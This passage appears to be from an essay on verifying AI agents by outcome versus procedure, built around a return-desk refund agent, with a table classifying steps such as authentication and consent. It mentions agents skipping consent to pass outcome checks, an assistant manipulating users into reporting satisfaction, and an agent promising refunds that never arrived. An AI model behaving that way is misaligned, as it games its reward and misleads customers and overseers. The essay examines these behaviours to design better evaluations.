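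*The Critical Horizon* (2026) points out that under outcome supervision, a learner can find out whether a step was valid only from its effect on the outcome. Runs A and B at the return desk have the same outcome, so more data wouldn't help a learner tell them apart. The theory in *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* implies that outcome training may not teach a model to judge steps when success depends on them only loosely.

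The theory of step rewards can also assume that only the outcome matters. *Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026) works out when step rewards are safe, meaning that whatever behaviour earns the most step reward also gives the best outcome. This condition is sensible for mathematics, but a return-desk agent may pass the outcome check more often if it skips the consent question. In that case, asking the question could not earn the most reward under any step reward that meets the condition. The shop wants a reward that breaks the condition, because it would rather complete fewer refunds than issue them without consent.

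Uesato and colleagues expected mathematics to be a special case, because a wrong step usually leads to a wrong answer. Elsewhere, bad behaviour can improve the measured result, as when an assistant manipulates users into reporting that they are satisfied. The researchers recommend outcome feedback when a measure is reliable and complete. Chip design may come close to meeting this standard, since engineers can measure a layout's area and power consumption, and few people could say which design steps were right. The return desk's database reliably records refunds, but it doesn't record everything the shop owes its customers.

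### A test for each proposed step

The following test draws on these arguments, although none of the cited papers proposes it in this form. Before adding a step to a procedure verifier, a developer can ask:

1. Does the task-giver, the law or another person's right require this step, whatever the result?
2. Does the step guard against a failure that the final state wouldn't show?
3. Is it merely one way to reach the goal?

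A step that someone requires for its own sake belongs in the procedure check, and breaking a serious requirement should fail the run. If a step is a safeguard, the developer should be able to name the failure it prevents, and can often plant that failure in some test tasks and rely on the outcome check. A step that is only one way to reach the goal shouldn't affect the verdict, though the developer may still measure it to reduce costs.

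| Step | Why it might matter | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Authentication | It protects the account holder | The trace, including in tasks with an impostor |
| Consent | The customer has a right to decide | The trace |
| Mandatory calculator | It prevents errors or leaves a record for auditors | The figure, and the trace if someone needs the record |
| Re-reading a record after a change | It reveals a change that silently failed | The outcome in tasks with a planted failure |
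| Order of two harmless lookups | It doesn't | Nothing |

The shop owes authentication to the account holder, who may not be the person in the conversation. If they are the same person, an agent that skips authentication can leave the database in the same final state as one that performs it. In tasks with an impostor, the correct final state is an unchanged database, so an outcome check would catch an agent that issued the refund. But an agent might refuse a clumsy impostor without attempting authentication, so the trace check is still necessary.

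Consent is the clearest case for checking the procedure. The customer has a right to be asked, even if they would have agreed and the refund is correct. Tasks in which the customer declines are useful, but they can't show whether the agent asks customers who would agree.

The mandatory calculator is harder to classify. The company's rule seems to require the step, but the company may want only accurate figures, which a test can check directly. In real use, though, nobody may know the right figure, and the calculator then guards against mistakes that would go unnoticed. The developer can estimate this risk by testing the agent on 200 typical sums without the calculator. If it gets them all right, its error rate is probably below 1.5%, which may still be too high for payments.

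If auditors need a log of each calculation, a right answer doesn't excuse a missing tool call. But if the company would forgive every violation of the rule requiring that call, it should delete the rule. Keeping it makes compliance scores harder to interpret and gives the agent no way to tell which instructions matter.

Re-reading a record is a safeguard because, as Sharma and colleagues argue, a tool call can fail silently or return outdated results. In their airline example, however, both cancellations had worked. A better test would resemble run G, in which the refund tool reports success but no money arrives. An agent that looks at the payment table can try again or tell the customer about the problem. Otherwise, it will promise money that never arrived, which a check on the final state and closing message can detect. The task is fair only if the agent can read the payment table and the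 verifier accepts an honest report when a retry fails.

The order of two harmless lookups shouldn't affect the verdict. For example, the agent can read the record for order 17 before or after the card details without harming anyone or causing a failure. But the order matters when permission to open one record, such as a patient's medical file, is stored in another. The agent must then check the permission first to protect the patient's privacy, even if the final state is the same either way.

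The test doesn't settle whose requirement should prevail when two parties disagree. The loophole Opus 4.5 found may have been better for the passenger, but the airline set the policy. If the airline accepts what its policy allows, the developer should widen the expected final state, which was too narrow. Otherwise, the airline should rewrite the policy before anyone penalizes an agent for following it.
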